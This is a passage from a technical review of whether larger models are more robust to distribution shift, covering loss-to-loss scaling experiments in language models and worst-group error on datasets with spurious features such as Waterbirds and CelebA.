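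A larger model doesn't always have higher accuracy, even on ID data. After training on SNLI, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model scored 80.4% on SNLI and 61.4% on MNLI, while the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% and 70.7%. With so few training examples, the outcome may depend heavily on how well the training settings suit each model. Models of different sizes in a published family also aren't always pretrained on the same amount of text.

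Boglioni and colleagues asked whether a model that does well on one shifted test also does well on others. These scores suggest that it often does, but the researchers warn that differences in size and ID accuracy between models could produce the same pattern. Their main analysis therefore followed each model separately and controlled for ID accuracy. At many points during fine-tuning, they calculated how far each OOD score was above or below what ID accuracy predicted, then checked whether a model that scored above the prediction on one test also did so on others. Sometimes it did, and sometimes it scored below the prediction instead, depending on the model and the pair of tests. The links between tests didn't grow stronger with model size. If large models had some general resistance to shift, we might expect their results on different tests to rise and fall together more consistently.

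Other recent comparisons within model families use artificial changes to the text, so they are only indirect evidence about natural shift. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) added typing errors to 10% of the input. The smallest Gemma models lost 9.9% of their score, and the largest lost 3.7%. Like retention, the percentage lost tends to shrink as accuracy rises, so these figures could overstate the benefit of size.

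*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tested models on math problems in several languages, with the text split into tokens in unusual ways. Models with 4 billion to 14 billion parameters scored almost the same on normally split text, 44 or 45, but their relative loss on the altered text fell from 21% to 16% as size increased. In this test, larger models seem more robust at equal accuracy. However, *TokSuite* (2025) compared models of one design with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and found almost no change in robustness to most alterations of the text, even though average accuracy on unaltered questions rose from 78% to 93%.

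## Language-model pretraining experiments that hold the data fixed

Researchers who fine-tune published language models usually have little control over the text used in pretraining. To get that control, some groups train models of several sizes from scratch on one *corpus*, or collection of text. They usually measure loss instead of accuracy, because small language models often do no better than chance on hard tests, while loss still shows gradual improvement. The method has four steps:

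1. Train models of several sizes on the same corpus and save checkpoints along the way.
2. Measure each checkpoint's loss on held-out text from that corpus and on some other dataset.
3. Plot one point per checkpoint, with the familiar loss on the horizontal axis and the other loss on the vertical axis.
4. Check whether the points for small and large models lie on one curve.

If models of different sizes fall on the same curve when loss on another dataset is plotted against loss on familiar data, size only changes a model's position on that curve. If larger models have lower loss on the other dataset than small models with the same familiar loss, their curve is lower, which is the counterpart of effective robustness. The method gives many comparisons at equal familiar loss, because a large model early in training often has the same loss as a small one that has trained for much longer.

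This design holds the kind of text fixed but not the amount, since later checkpoints have trained on more tokens. The difference matters little if training on more tokens also just moves a model along the curve.

### Web pages, books and Wikipedia

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) made an early version of this comparison in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They measured loss on WebText2 and on books, Wikipedia and a general crawl of the web.

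Loss on the other text fell smoothly as models grew, in parallel with loss on WebText2. Kaplan and colleagues also followed one large model through training and compared it with fully trained models of various sizes. When the large model matched a fully trained model's loss on WebText2, the two had about the same loss on the other text. The number of layers made no difference either.

The difference between the two losses was roughly constant and, if anything, grew very slowly with size, so by this measure the larger models were no more robust. Because loss is a negative logarithm, a constant difference of 0.3, for example, would mean that the probability of the correct token is typically about 74% as high on the other text at every model size.

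They were still better models. With plentiful data, loss on WebText2 followed

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076,

where N_c is a constant and N is the number of parameters, not counting the embeddings, which are tables that turn tokens into numbers. A tenfold increase in N therefore cuts the loss by about 16%. Loss on the other collections fell with nearly the same exponent. *Unraveling the Mystery of Scaling Laws* (2024) reports a similar pattern, with trends on different kinds of text that differ only in their constant terms.

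### The shifted power law

Kaplan and colleagues tested only a few kinds of text, and a straight line described the relation well. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, used six more varied corpora, one of which is entirely computer code. They trained 88 models on each, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and found that some of the relations are curved. They describe them with a *shifted power law*:

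L_y = K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

- L_x and L_y are the same model's losses on datasets x and y. Here x is familiar text and y is the other dataset.
- E_x and E_y are the losses that would remain on x and y if the model had unlimited parameters and unlimited text from its training corpus.
- K and κ are constants fitted to the results. K sets the scale, and κ determines how the curve bends.

E_x is above zero because no model can predict text perfectly. E_y also includes the loss that remains because the model learned from a different corpus. If κ is 1, the relation is a straight line. If κ is above 1, equal improvements on x bring smaller and smaller improvements on y, and if κ is below 1, they bring larger and larger ones.

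Many of the curves between corpora were close to straight. The main exceptions were the curves for models trained on text with little or no code and tested on code, where κ was above 1. Getting better at English eventually did little to improve these models' predictions of code. On multiple-choice tests, κ was often below 1.

To estimate E_x and E_y, Brandfonbrener and colleagues fit each loss as a function of the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

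L(N, D) = E + ( (A/N)^(α/β) + B/D )^β,

where A, B, α and β are also fitted constants. This equation helps to explain what a shared curve means. Let u be the sum inside the outer brackets. Then L_x − E_x equals u^β, and the shifted power law makes L_y − E_y equal to K · u^(βκ). Size and tokens affect both losses only through u. A large model with few tokens and a small model with many can have the same u, in which case they have the same loss on both datasets.

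If extra parameters had helped more, relative to extra tokens, on unfamiliar text than on familiar text, no single u would determine both losses, and models of different sizes would lie on different curves.

A larger model can still do better on both datasets when the curve is shared. This invented example uses K = 1.2, κ = 0.9, E_x = 1.8 and E_y = 2.5.

| Model | Loss on familiar text | Loss on other text | Difference |
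|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.80 | 3.70 | 0.90 |
| Large, same tokens | 2.40 | 3.26 | 0.86 |
| Small, more tokens | 2.40 | 3.26 | 0.86 |
| Unlimited size and tokens | 1.80 | 2.50 | 0.70 |

The large model does better than the small one both on text like its training data and on text from other distributions. But a small model trained on more tokens does just as well on the other distributions once it reaches the same loss on text like its training data. For a developer who has no more text, a larger model may be the only way to reach that loss.

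The last row shows that even with unlimited parameters and tokens, the model would still have a loss of 2.50 on the other text. A model trained directly on that text might do much better. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that this remaining loss can be substantial even between similar mixtures of web text. The remaining loss is an extrapolation, so nobody can check it directly, but their equations did predict the losses of six models with 3.3 billion parameters, which used about 20 times as much computation as any model in the fit.

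If the amount of text is also fixed, making the model larger can't take it to the end of the curve. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a similar equation, without the constant E, to their own models. For a corpus of 22 billion tokens, it gives a loss of 2.77 at 100 million parameters, 2.37 at a billion and 2.12 at 10 billion, which is larger than any model they trained. The loss it predicts stays above about 2.00 however large the model is.

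### Task scores at equal loss

The models in these experiments are small by current standards. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, for 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. About every 43 billion tokens, they saved a checkpoint and tested it on 12 tasks, including trivia, reading comprehension, exam questions and math problems.

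When they plotted task scores against pretraining loss, the three sizes fell on the same curve. At a loss of about 2.0, for example, checkpoints of different sizes were indistinguishable on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, to completion on between 33 billion and 500 billion tokens, because checkpoints from the middle of a run might behave differently from finished models. The finished models gave the same result.

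On MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options each, scores stayed near 25%, the level expected from guessing, until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. Three other tasks had almost the same threshold. Such a threshold can make an effect of loss look like an effect of size. If a small model finishes training at a loss of 2.3 and a large one at 2.1, only the large one does better than guessing, but a small model that reached 2.1 should too.

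Du and colleagues found one exception in published results for Meta's LLaMA models. In the first 10% of training, but not afterwards, the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller LLaMA models with the same loss. The researchers took these values from graphs and suspect that the exception comes from the way Meta smoothed the values.

In explaining why loss should predict task scores, they write that if the corpus contains nothing like a given question, the loss on its answer may also depend on other factors, such as model size. Such questions involve the largest distribution shifts, and a score averaged over a whole task could hide an advantage of larger models on them.

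### Changing one thing at a time

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of what moves the curve. It applies the reasoning behind the accuracy trend in vision to over 6,000 language-model checkpoints. Some come from published model families with up to 20 billion parameters, and the researchers trained the rest themselves, using the Llama and Mamba architectures. Llama is a transformer, while Mamba carries a running summary through the text instead of relating every token to every other.

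They used three corpora: FineWeb-Edu, web pages chosen for their educational content; C4, a more general collection of web pages; and The Pile, a mixture of many sources, with its copyrighted material removed. They measured each model's loss on held-out text from five corpora and on nine multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. For the tests, they measured only the loss on the correct answer.

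For each setup, they fitted the shifted power law to 200 to 800 checkpoints. They then changed one part of the setup, trained new models from scratch, and checked whether the new checkpoints lay on the original curve. This table gives the area between the original curve and the new one.

| What changed | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Training corpus | 0.22 |
| Architecture | 0.02 |
| Model size | 0.02 |
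| Optimizer settings | 0.02 |
| Length of text the model sees at once | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) | 0.01 |

Losses are in bits per byte, so models with different tokenizers can be compared. The area between curves covers familiar losses from 0 to 2, so the average vertical distance between them is half the area, or 0.11 bits per byte for a change of corpus and 0.01 for a change of model size. The areas have no reported margins of error, and differences among the smallest ones are probably not meaningful.

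Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied size by combining three widths with three depths, which gave nine Llama and nine Mamba models. Their appendix lists sizes from 59 million to 420 million parameters. The 59 million is almost certainly a misprint for 69 million, because the smallest Llama's token tables alone contain about 66 million parameters. It has separate tables for input and output, and each stores 256 numbers for each of about 128,000 tokens.

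The test of size is also stronger than it looks, because without the tables the Llama models range from about 3 million to about 150 million parameters, a roughly fiftyfold difference instead of a sixfold one. Neither width nor depth visibly affected the curve on any corpus.

### Two models with equal validation loss

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also compare individual models after about 8 billion tokens of training. These are the results for the two largest Llama models, with validation loss averaged over the five corpora and test loss averaged over five of the multiple-choice tests.

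| Parameters | Training corpus | Validation loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 million | FineWeb-Edu | 3.67 | 4.36 |
| 417 million | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| 365 million | C4 | 3.67 | 4.92 |
| 417 million | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |

The two 417-million-parameter models have the same amount of training and the same validation loss, but the one trained on FineWeb-Edu has a test loss 0.74 lower. On each corpus, the larger model has lower validation loss and test loss than the smaller one, as expected if the corpus sets the curve relating the two losses and increasing size moves a model down that curve.

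But most of the 0.74 comes from one test. On MMLU, the FineWeb-Edu model has a loss of 2.24 and the C4 model 5.33, perhaps because educational pages contain more exam-style questions. Without MMLU, the averages are 4.49 and 4.65, and the C4 model is better on two of the remaining tests, HellaSwag and PIQA. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) argue that averages like these can hide differences between the groups of data they combine, and propose tracking how the gap between particular test distributions changes as models grow. However, they trained their 255 transformers at matched compute budgets, so a larger model in their comparisons trains on fewer tokens.

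The individual results also suggest that architecture can affect loss on some tests. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the larger Llama trained on FineWeb-Edu has a loss of 5.73, while the matching Mamba has a loss of 5.27. This 0.46 difference is nearly as large as the 0.52 difference between the FineWeb-Edu and C4 Llamas on the same test. However, each loss comes from a single model, and the two architectures have nearly equal losses when trained on the other corpora.

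Mayilvahanan and colleagues usually put loss on FineWeb-Edu text on the horizontal axis, even for models trained on C4 or The Pile. For those models it isn't a true in-distribution (ID) test, so some of the apparent effect of the corpus, the shift between curves, could be the mismatch that Shi and colleagues identified in vision. Using C4 text on that axis still gave separate curves, but then the FineWeb-Edu models were mismatched. This problem doesn't affect the finding about size, because the small and large models on each curve share a corpus.

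### How close these tests come to natural shift

*LLMs on the Line* is strong evidence that size doesn't change the relation between these losses, at least for models with a few hundred million parameters. It is less clear whether the paper also shows that size adds no robustness to natural distribution shift because, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge, they lacked paired in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets. SQuAD and the new questions that Miller and colleagues collected are such a pair, because the task stays the same while the source changes. A multiple-choice test differs from web text in task and format as well as source. The comparisons between corpora come closer to natural shift, and also show no effect of size.

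Lower loss also doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. Suppose a model's probability for the correct answer rises from 1% to 2% while its probability for a wrong answer rises from 2% to 4%. The loss on the correct answer falls by 0.69, but the wrong answer is still more probable. Something similar may have happened with the Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu. They never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, although their loss on it followed the power law. If larger models were better at ruling out plausible wrong answers on unfamiliar questions, their accuracy would improve without any change in this curve.

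*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on individual tasks varies considerably from one checkpoint to the next, particularly for small models, while bits per byte gives smoother trends. That variation could easily hide a small effect of model size on accuracy.

A properly paired comparison exists for one natural shift, the passage of time. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained two versions of a 287-million-parameter model on training sets of equal size. One set contained only text written before the test period of 2018 and 2019, while the other included text from that period. They tested both versions on the same articles and measured *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

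| Test text | Trained on text from the test period | Trained on earlier text | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (WMT) | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6% |
| News (a larger collection) | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16% |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 21.38 | 23.07 | 8% |

Models trained on older text fell further behind those trained on newer text as the test articles got more recent. Making the model about 60% larger didn't slow this decline, and a smaller model trained on newer text could outperform the larger one. A 60% increase is modest, so the experiment can't rule out a benefit at much greater sizes.

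There is good reason to expect little benefit from extra parameters, though, because they can't supply facts that are missing from the training data. Much of the decline in performance came from names and words that became common only after training ended, such as "Novichok". On the WMT news, the model's perplexity for such words was about 110, five times its overall perplexity.

The text in a model's context can sometimes help it predict new words. When a new word first appeared in an article, perplexity was 695. At the second appearance it fell to 76, if the first was still within the model's context. A larger model that used context better might therefore cope better with new words, even if its training text were just as old.

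*SuperValid* (2026) trained models of several sizes on the same data and also found that loss on a specially written out-of-distribution validation set fell steadily as the models grew. This alone doesn't show extra robustness, because the larger models presumably had lower in-distribution loss too.

### Equal loss, different results

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that language models with the same pretraining loss can perform differently on downstream tasks. In its experiments, larger models did better on these tasks than smaller ones with the same loss. Models that continued training after their loss had stopped falling also tended to improve on them.

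These differences appear mainly when pretraining loss is close to the lowest possible value. Many parameter settings then give almost the same loss, but some transfer better to new tasks, and model size and training method affect which setting training reaches. Du and colleagues respond that large language models are far from this point, and that the result is for fine-tuned models, while they tested theirs only with prompts. Both are fair reasons to trust the shared curve for prompted models. But people often fine-tune a language model before using it, and then the curve may not hold.

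Even before fine-tuning, two models with the same average loss can differ in which tokens they predict well. One might predict nearly every token moderately well, while the other predicts common tokens very well and rare ones badly. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes that such differences may reflect different abilities, and forecasts task performance from the probabilities of individual tokens rather than only their average. In chemistry, *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) compared models of seven sizes trained on the same data. The larger models consistently reached lower pretraining loss, but on some tasks that loss did not predict performance.

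*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) shows that a language model with lower pretraining loss can do worse after fine-tuning. It compared models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens, that differed only in weight decay. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 increased a one-billion-parameter model's pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.706, but the model did noticeably better after fine-tuning. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found that weight decay doesn't move the loss-to-loss curve, but they tried only values of 0.1 and 0.033 and didn't fine-tune their models. Their finding that size doesn't move the curve comes from the same kind of test, so it also might not hold for fine-tuned models.

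## Classifiers trained on data with a known spurious feature

Some researchers use training sets with a known spurious feature, so they can count how often it suggests the wrong label and measure the error on those examples. This directly tests whether extra parameters make a model rely more on misleading features. Published results differ, largely because the researchers trained their models differently.

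### Worst-group error and reweighting

Waterbirds is the best-known dataset of this kind. Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of forests, lakes and oceans, and a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, most waterbirds have a water background and most landbirds a land background, so the classifier can usually get the right answer from the background alone.

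Label and background together define four groups. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, count only 56 waterbirds on land among the 4,795 training images. In symbols,

worst-group error = max over groups g of e(g),

where e(g) is the share of test examples in group g that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose it gets every waterbird on land wrong and everything else right. Its average error, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, is then only 1.2%, but its worst-group error is 100%.

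Worst-group error is also an upper limit on overall error when only the mix of groups changes. If the groups appear in new proportions q(g), the overall error is Σ q(g) · e(g), a weighted average of the group errors, which can't exceed the largest of them. The limit doesn't apply to new kinds of picture, such as birds at night.

Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), minimizes the average loss over the n training examples:

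(1/n) Σ loss(i).

The 56 waterbirds on land hardly affect this average. *Reweighting* divides each example's loss by p(g), the share of training examples in its group:

(1/n) Σ loss(i) / p(g).

For waterbirds on land, p(g) is 56/4,795, so each such image gets a weight of about 86. All four groups then have the same total weight. But the method requires a background label for every training image, and these labels are often missing in practice.

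### Larger models and reweighted training

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested how worst-group error changes as a reweighted model grows. They focused on *overparameterized* models, which are large enough to fit every training example without error.

On CelebA, the celebrity photographs in which gender is a misleading cue for blond hair, they trained a ResNet-10, a small ten-layer network, and varied its width from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds, they used a simpler design. They used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, with fixed parameters, to turn each picture into a list of numbers. They then computed up to 10,000 random features from that list and trained a logistic regression on them. Model size here is the number of random features.

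| Dataset | Reweighted, best small model | Reweighted, large models | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% | over 50% at every size |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best | about 44% |

The percentages are worst-group errors on test data, and "large" means the model had zero training error. The best small model for CelebA was the narrowest network, and the best one for Waterbirds had 90 random features. Unlike worst-group error, average error fell as the models grew, so anyone choosing by average error alone would have picked the large models.

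The large models classified every blond man in the CelebA training set correctly but did worst on blond men in the test set. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorizing, which means that a model fits the rare examples through patterns that don't carry over to new ones.

In the last column, ERM gave poor worst-group error at every size, so a large reweighted model on Waterbirds was about as bad as one trained with ERM. Increasing size seems mainly to have cancelled the benefit of reweighting, which a model trained without reweighting never had.

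### Why memorizing can favor the cue

A small model could solve the task with patterns that work for every group. A large model could use the same patterns and memorize the examples they misclassify, so it isn't obvious why it would rely on the background. Sagawa and colleagues built a simulation to investigate.

Each of the 3,000 training examples has a label *y* and a cue *a*, both either +1 or −1. They agree in 2,700 examples, the majority, and disagree in the other 300. The model's input is 200 numbers. One hundred of them represent the bird, and each is *y* plus random noise with a variance of 100. The other hundred represent the background, and each is *a* plus noise with a variance of only 1, which makes the background far easier to read than the bird.

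The simulation reproduced the pattern seen in the photographs. The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit all the training data, while very large models leveled off at around 55%. When the researchers replaced the spurious feature with pure noise, a large model did best.

Their explanation is that training tends to produce the solution that requires the least memorizing. The simulation's settings allow a rough calculation of how much each rule requires:

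1. Averaging the 100 bird numbers gives y plus noise with a variance of 1. The sign of this average is wrong with probability Φ(−1), or 15.9%. A model that uses only the bird therefore gets about 476 of the 3,000 training examples wrong.
2. Averaging the background numbers gives a plus noise with a variance of only 0.01, which almost always reveals the cue correctly. A model that uses only the background gets just the 300 minority examples wrong.
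3. A large model can fit these exceptions too, using accidental details of each one. It has to memorize 476 examples if it uses the bird and 300 if it uses the background.
4. The background therefore requires less memorizing. But the memorized details are useless on new examples, so the model fails on new minority examples despite fitting the old ones perfectly.

A small model can't memorize the minority examples, where the background doesn't match the bird. Under reweighting, these 300 examples together carry as much weight as the other 2,700, so a small model that relied on the background would have a large training loss, and it can get a lower loss by relying on the bird.

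A model can also use both kinds of information. This table extends the calculation to a rule that adds the two averages, and to two other versions of the data. The figures are the number of training examples each rule would have to memorize.

| Rule | 90% majority, clear cue | 50% majority, clear cue | 90% majority, noisy cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird only | 476 | 476 | 476 |
| Background only | 300 | 1,500 | 681 |
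| Both, equally weighted | 213 | 785 | 362 |

In the original simulation (the left column), the mixed rule needs the least memorizing. Its two halves cancel out on new minority examples, so its error on them is 50%, close to the 55% at which the large models leveled off.

Sagawa and colleagues found that size harms worst-group error only under two conditions, and the table suggests why. The majority must be large enough. With equal numbers of majority and minority examples, using the bird alone requires the least memorizing, and in the simulation large models then had lower worst-group error than all the small ones. The cue must also be informative enough compared with the real feature. They measure this by the ratio

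r = (noise variance of the real feature) / (noise variance of the cue),

which is 100 in the original simulation. Small models had the advantage only when r was at least about 1. The right column of the table shows r = 1, where the mixed rule still requires less memorizing than the bird alone.

This count is only a guide, since it compares three simple rules and gives every memorized example the same weight. The noise variances of real photographs are also unknown, so nobody can calculate r for Waterbirds.

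### A proof for linear classifiers

Sagawa and colleagues also proved that the effect can occur in a simpler setting, where each example has one number for the real feature, one for the cue, and N numbers of pure noise. The classifier is again a logistic regression, which predicts the label from the sign of a weighted sum of these numbers. Increasing N makes the model larger.

When N is large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular, so adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the weights changes the prediction for that example and hardly affects any other. Memorizing an example means adding such a multiple. If the noise vector has squared length s², raising its example's score by 1 takes a multiple of 1/s², which adds 1/s² to the squared length of the weights.

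The cost matters when a logistic regression can fit the data perfectly. Its weights then keep growing, and their direction approaches that of the *max-margin* classifier, which solves

minimize ‖w‖² subject to y(i) · (w · x(i)) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

So training favors the shortest weight vector that fits all the data. Let n_min be the number of minority examples. Under the theorem's conditions, some classifier that ignores the real feature fits the data with

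‖w‖² ≤ c₁ + c₂ · n_min / s²,

while every classifier that ignores the cue has

‖w‖² ≥ c₃ · n / s²,

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants. Using the cue means memorizing the minority. Using the real feature means memorizing a fixed fraction of all the examples, because the feature is noisy. If the minority is small enough, the cue gives the shorter weight vector.

The same argument explains why reweighting stops working once a model can fit all the data. The group weights change the loss but not the max-margin problem, so reweighted and ordinary training lead to the same classifier. This is consistent with the similar results that both methods give for large models on Waterbirds.

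The full theorem also covers classifiers that use both features. It shows that a sufficiently large model has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability, while a reweighted model with no noise features can have a worst-group error below 1/4. However, the theorem's conditions are extreme, because the minority must contain at least 100 examples but make up at most one example in 2,001, which requires a training set of more than 200,000. In Waterbirds, waterbirds on land by themselves make up more than one example in 100.

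The proof therefore shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that it caused the results on photographs. Sagawa and colleagues also suggest that the real feature might be perfectly reliable but harder to compute than the cue, in which case training might favor the cue because it is simple.

### Throwing away most of the data

If large models use the cue because the majority is so large, removing majority examples should help. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by *subsampling*. They randomly cut every group to the size of the smallest one, then trained with ordinary ERM on the remaining 3.4% of the CelebA training data and 4.6% of the Waterbirds training data.

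When models were trained on the subsample, increasing their size lowered average and worst-group error on both datasets and in the simulation. On CelebA, a large model trained on the subsample had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for a small model trained on all the data with reweighting. Their average errors were almost equal, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

Subsampling raises average error, though. The widest network's average error was only 4.6% after ordinary training on all the CelebA data, less than half the error after subsampling. Someone who expects the usual mix of people might reasonably prefer the ordinarily trained network, despite its failures on blond men.

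Strong *regularization*, a penalty on large weights, also reduced the harm. It stopped large reweighted models from fitting every training example, and their worst-group error fell. Larger models then seemed to do better than small ones on Waterbirds, but a small model was still the best on CelebA. So the harm depends on whether a model can fit the whole training set, which parameter count only partly determines.

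### Larger pretrained networks

Pham and colleagues assumed that the groups were unknown and so couldn't be reweighted or subsampled. They trained every model with ordinary ERM until it had almost no training error, and varied the size of the whole network. For images, they compared ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, several depths of the older VGG design, and networks of different widths. For text, they varied BERT from 2 to 12 layers and from 128 to 768 units wide.

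They ran the ResNet and BERT comparisons with both pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch. Larger pretrained networks had lower worst-group error on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset called MNLI earlier, but size made little difference on two CelebA tasks. For networks trained from scratch, size neither helped nor hurt on any dataset.

| Experiment | Objective | Starting point | What grew | Worst-group error in larger models |
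|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, CelebA | Reweighted | Random weights | Width of a ResNet-10 | Higher |
| Sagawa and colleagues, Waterbirds | Reweighted | Fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 | Number of random features | Higher beyond about 90 features |
| Pham and colleagues, Waterbirds and MultiNLI | ERM | Pretrained weights | Whole network | Lower |
| Pham and colleagues, CelebA | ERM | Pretrained weights | Whole network | About the same |
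| Pham and colleagues, all datasets | ERM | Random weights | Whole network | About the same |

The two studies are consistent with each other. Both cover ordinary training without group weights, and neither found that a larger model does worse on the worst group in that setting. When Pham and colleagues repeated the random-feature experiment on Waterbirds with ERM, worst-group error fell at first and then stayed near 50% beyond about 1,000 features.

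The studies also varied model size in different ways. Sagawa's larger Waterbirds models could memorize more, but they all took their input features from the same ResNet-18. A pretrained ResNet-152 can represent the bird itself better. In the simulation, halving the standard deviation of the noise in the bird features would reduce the number of examples that a bird-only rule must memorize from 476 to 68, compared with 300 for a background-only rule. Better pretrained features could therefore make the bird easier to use than the background. This is a plausible explanation for the improvement, but Pham and colleagues didn't test it, and a larger network might also represent the background better.

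They report that replacing a pretrained ResNet-18 with a ResNet-152 reduced worst-group error on Waterbirds by about 18.39%, but don't say whether the reduction is relative or in percentage points. If the error started at 60%, for example, a relative reduction would leave it at about 49%, while a reduction in percentage points would leave it at about 42%.

The larger network would still fail on a large share of waterbirds on land. Pham and colleagues report a worst-group error of 60.5% for one of their ERM models on Waterbirds, without giving its size. They also quote 15.4% from earlier work that used *group DRO*, a method that minimizes the loss on the worst-performing group. The models may differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that group labels help much more than extra layers. They recommend group DRO when the labels are available and larger pretrained models when they aren't.

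Their results also don't show that larger models are more robust at equal average accuracy, because they didn't compare small and large networks with the same average error. Liu and colleagues made that comparison with BERT.

### Balancing the classes

Someone who doesn't know the groups can still use the labels to make the classes equal in size. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that whether a larger model helps can depend on how the classes are balanced.

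They compared three methods. *Subsetting* removes examples from the larger class, *upsampling* draws examples from the smaller class more often, and *upweighting* gives the smaller class more weight in the loss. CelebA has 5.71 times as many people without blond hair as with it, so upsampling shows the network each blond man far more often. With long training, worst-group accuracy (100% minus worst-group error) collapsed, probably because the network memorized these few men. Subsetting worked much better. It kept all the blond men and raised their share of the training set from 0.9% to about 3%.

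Subsetting hurt performance on Waterbirds. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.31 to 1, so subsetting removed about 70% of the landbird images, including many of the rare ones with a water background. The best method was a mixture that removed some landbird images and then upsampled the waterbirds, reaching a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%.

LaBonte and colleagues then fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, a modern convolutional network, on images and five sizes of BERT on text. These pretrained networks had 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. All the ConvNeXt-V2 networks had the same ImageNet pretraining, and all the BERT models were pretrained on the same books and Wikipedia text, so the larger models in either family had no advantage in pretraining data.

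With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. The improvement was up to 12% among models that fitted all the training data and up to 40% among models that didn't. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, increasing model size had no effect on worst-group accuracy or lowered it. The largest declines were on CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are a misleading cue for toxicity.

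On Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy kept rising well after the models became large enough to fit every training example, so passing that point needn't harm the worst group. On CivilComments, accuracy fell slightly after that point. LaBonte and colleagues don't know why the datasets differ, but they suggest it may be due to the relative informativeness of the cue, which Sagawa's simulation varied.

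They also repeated Pham's ResNet experiments with balanced classes. On Waterbirds, size now helped much more, whether they trained the whole network or only its final layer. On CelebA, balancing improved worst-group accuracy at every size, but larger ResNets still did no better than small ones. Larger ConvNeXt networks did better on CelebA, so the effect of size depends on the network family as well as the training method.

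Sagawa and colleagues found that increasing model size was harmful, which LaBonte and colleagues attribute to ordinary training on unbalanced classes. But Sagawa and colleagues found this harm in training that already gave all four groups equal weight, which also balances the classes, so class balancing can't be the whole reason the two studies disagree. Pretraining is a more likely reason, since LaBonte's larger models had all learned better image features before training on the bird images, while Sagawa's had only more width or more random features.

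The positive result also depends on choosing the right balancing method, which LaBonte and colleagues did using validation data with group labels. This is a minor limitation, because they found that two selection rules that need no group labels often led to the same choice. A more important limitation is that they didn't compare models at equal average accuracy, so their result, like Pham's, shows better performance on the worst group but doesn't show effective robustness.

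### Larger networks trained from scratch

Newer evidence on networks without pretraining comes from Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. They compared two ways of classifying. An ordinary, or *discriminative*, classifier learns the probability of each label y given an input x. A *generative* classifier learns how probable the input is for each label and then applies Bayes' rule:

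p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) · p(y).

To learn p(x | y), it has to model the whole picture, including both the bird and the background.

The generative classifiers did better on the worst group or the shifted test on all five datasets. On Waterbirds, their worst-group accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for ordinary training. The generative image model had 395 million parameters and a ResNet-50 has 26 million, so Li and colleagues had to check whether size explained the improvement.

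They trained ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 from scratch, trying four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay for each, whereas Pham and colleagues had used the same settings for every size. Larger networks did no better on Waterbirds or on Camelyon17, the tissue slides from different hospitals. On FMoW, a set of satellite photographs from different regions and years, ResNet-101 did better than ResNet-50, but ResNet-152 did no better than ResNet-101.

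The Waterbirds result agrees with Pham's finding for networks trained from scratch. Camelyon17 and FMoW are closer to ordinary natural shifts because their images come from a new hospital or later years, with no planted cue. The range of sizes is narrow, though. ResNet-152 has only a little over twice as many parameters as ResNet-50 and far fewer than the generative model, so the image experiments alone can't rule out a benefit from a much larger discriminative network.

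A comparison on CivilComments deals with that objection better because both classifiers had the same architecture and the same number of parameters:

| Training objective | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Generative | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Changing the objective raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points without adding parameters. It also lowered average accuracy by 12 points, so the generative classifier isn't better on both measures.

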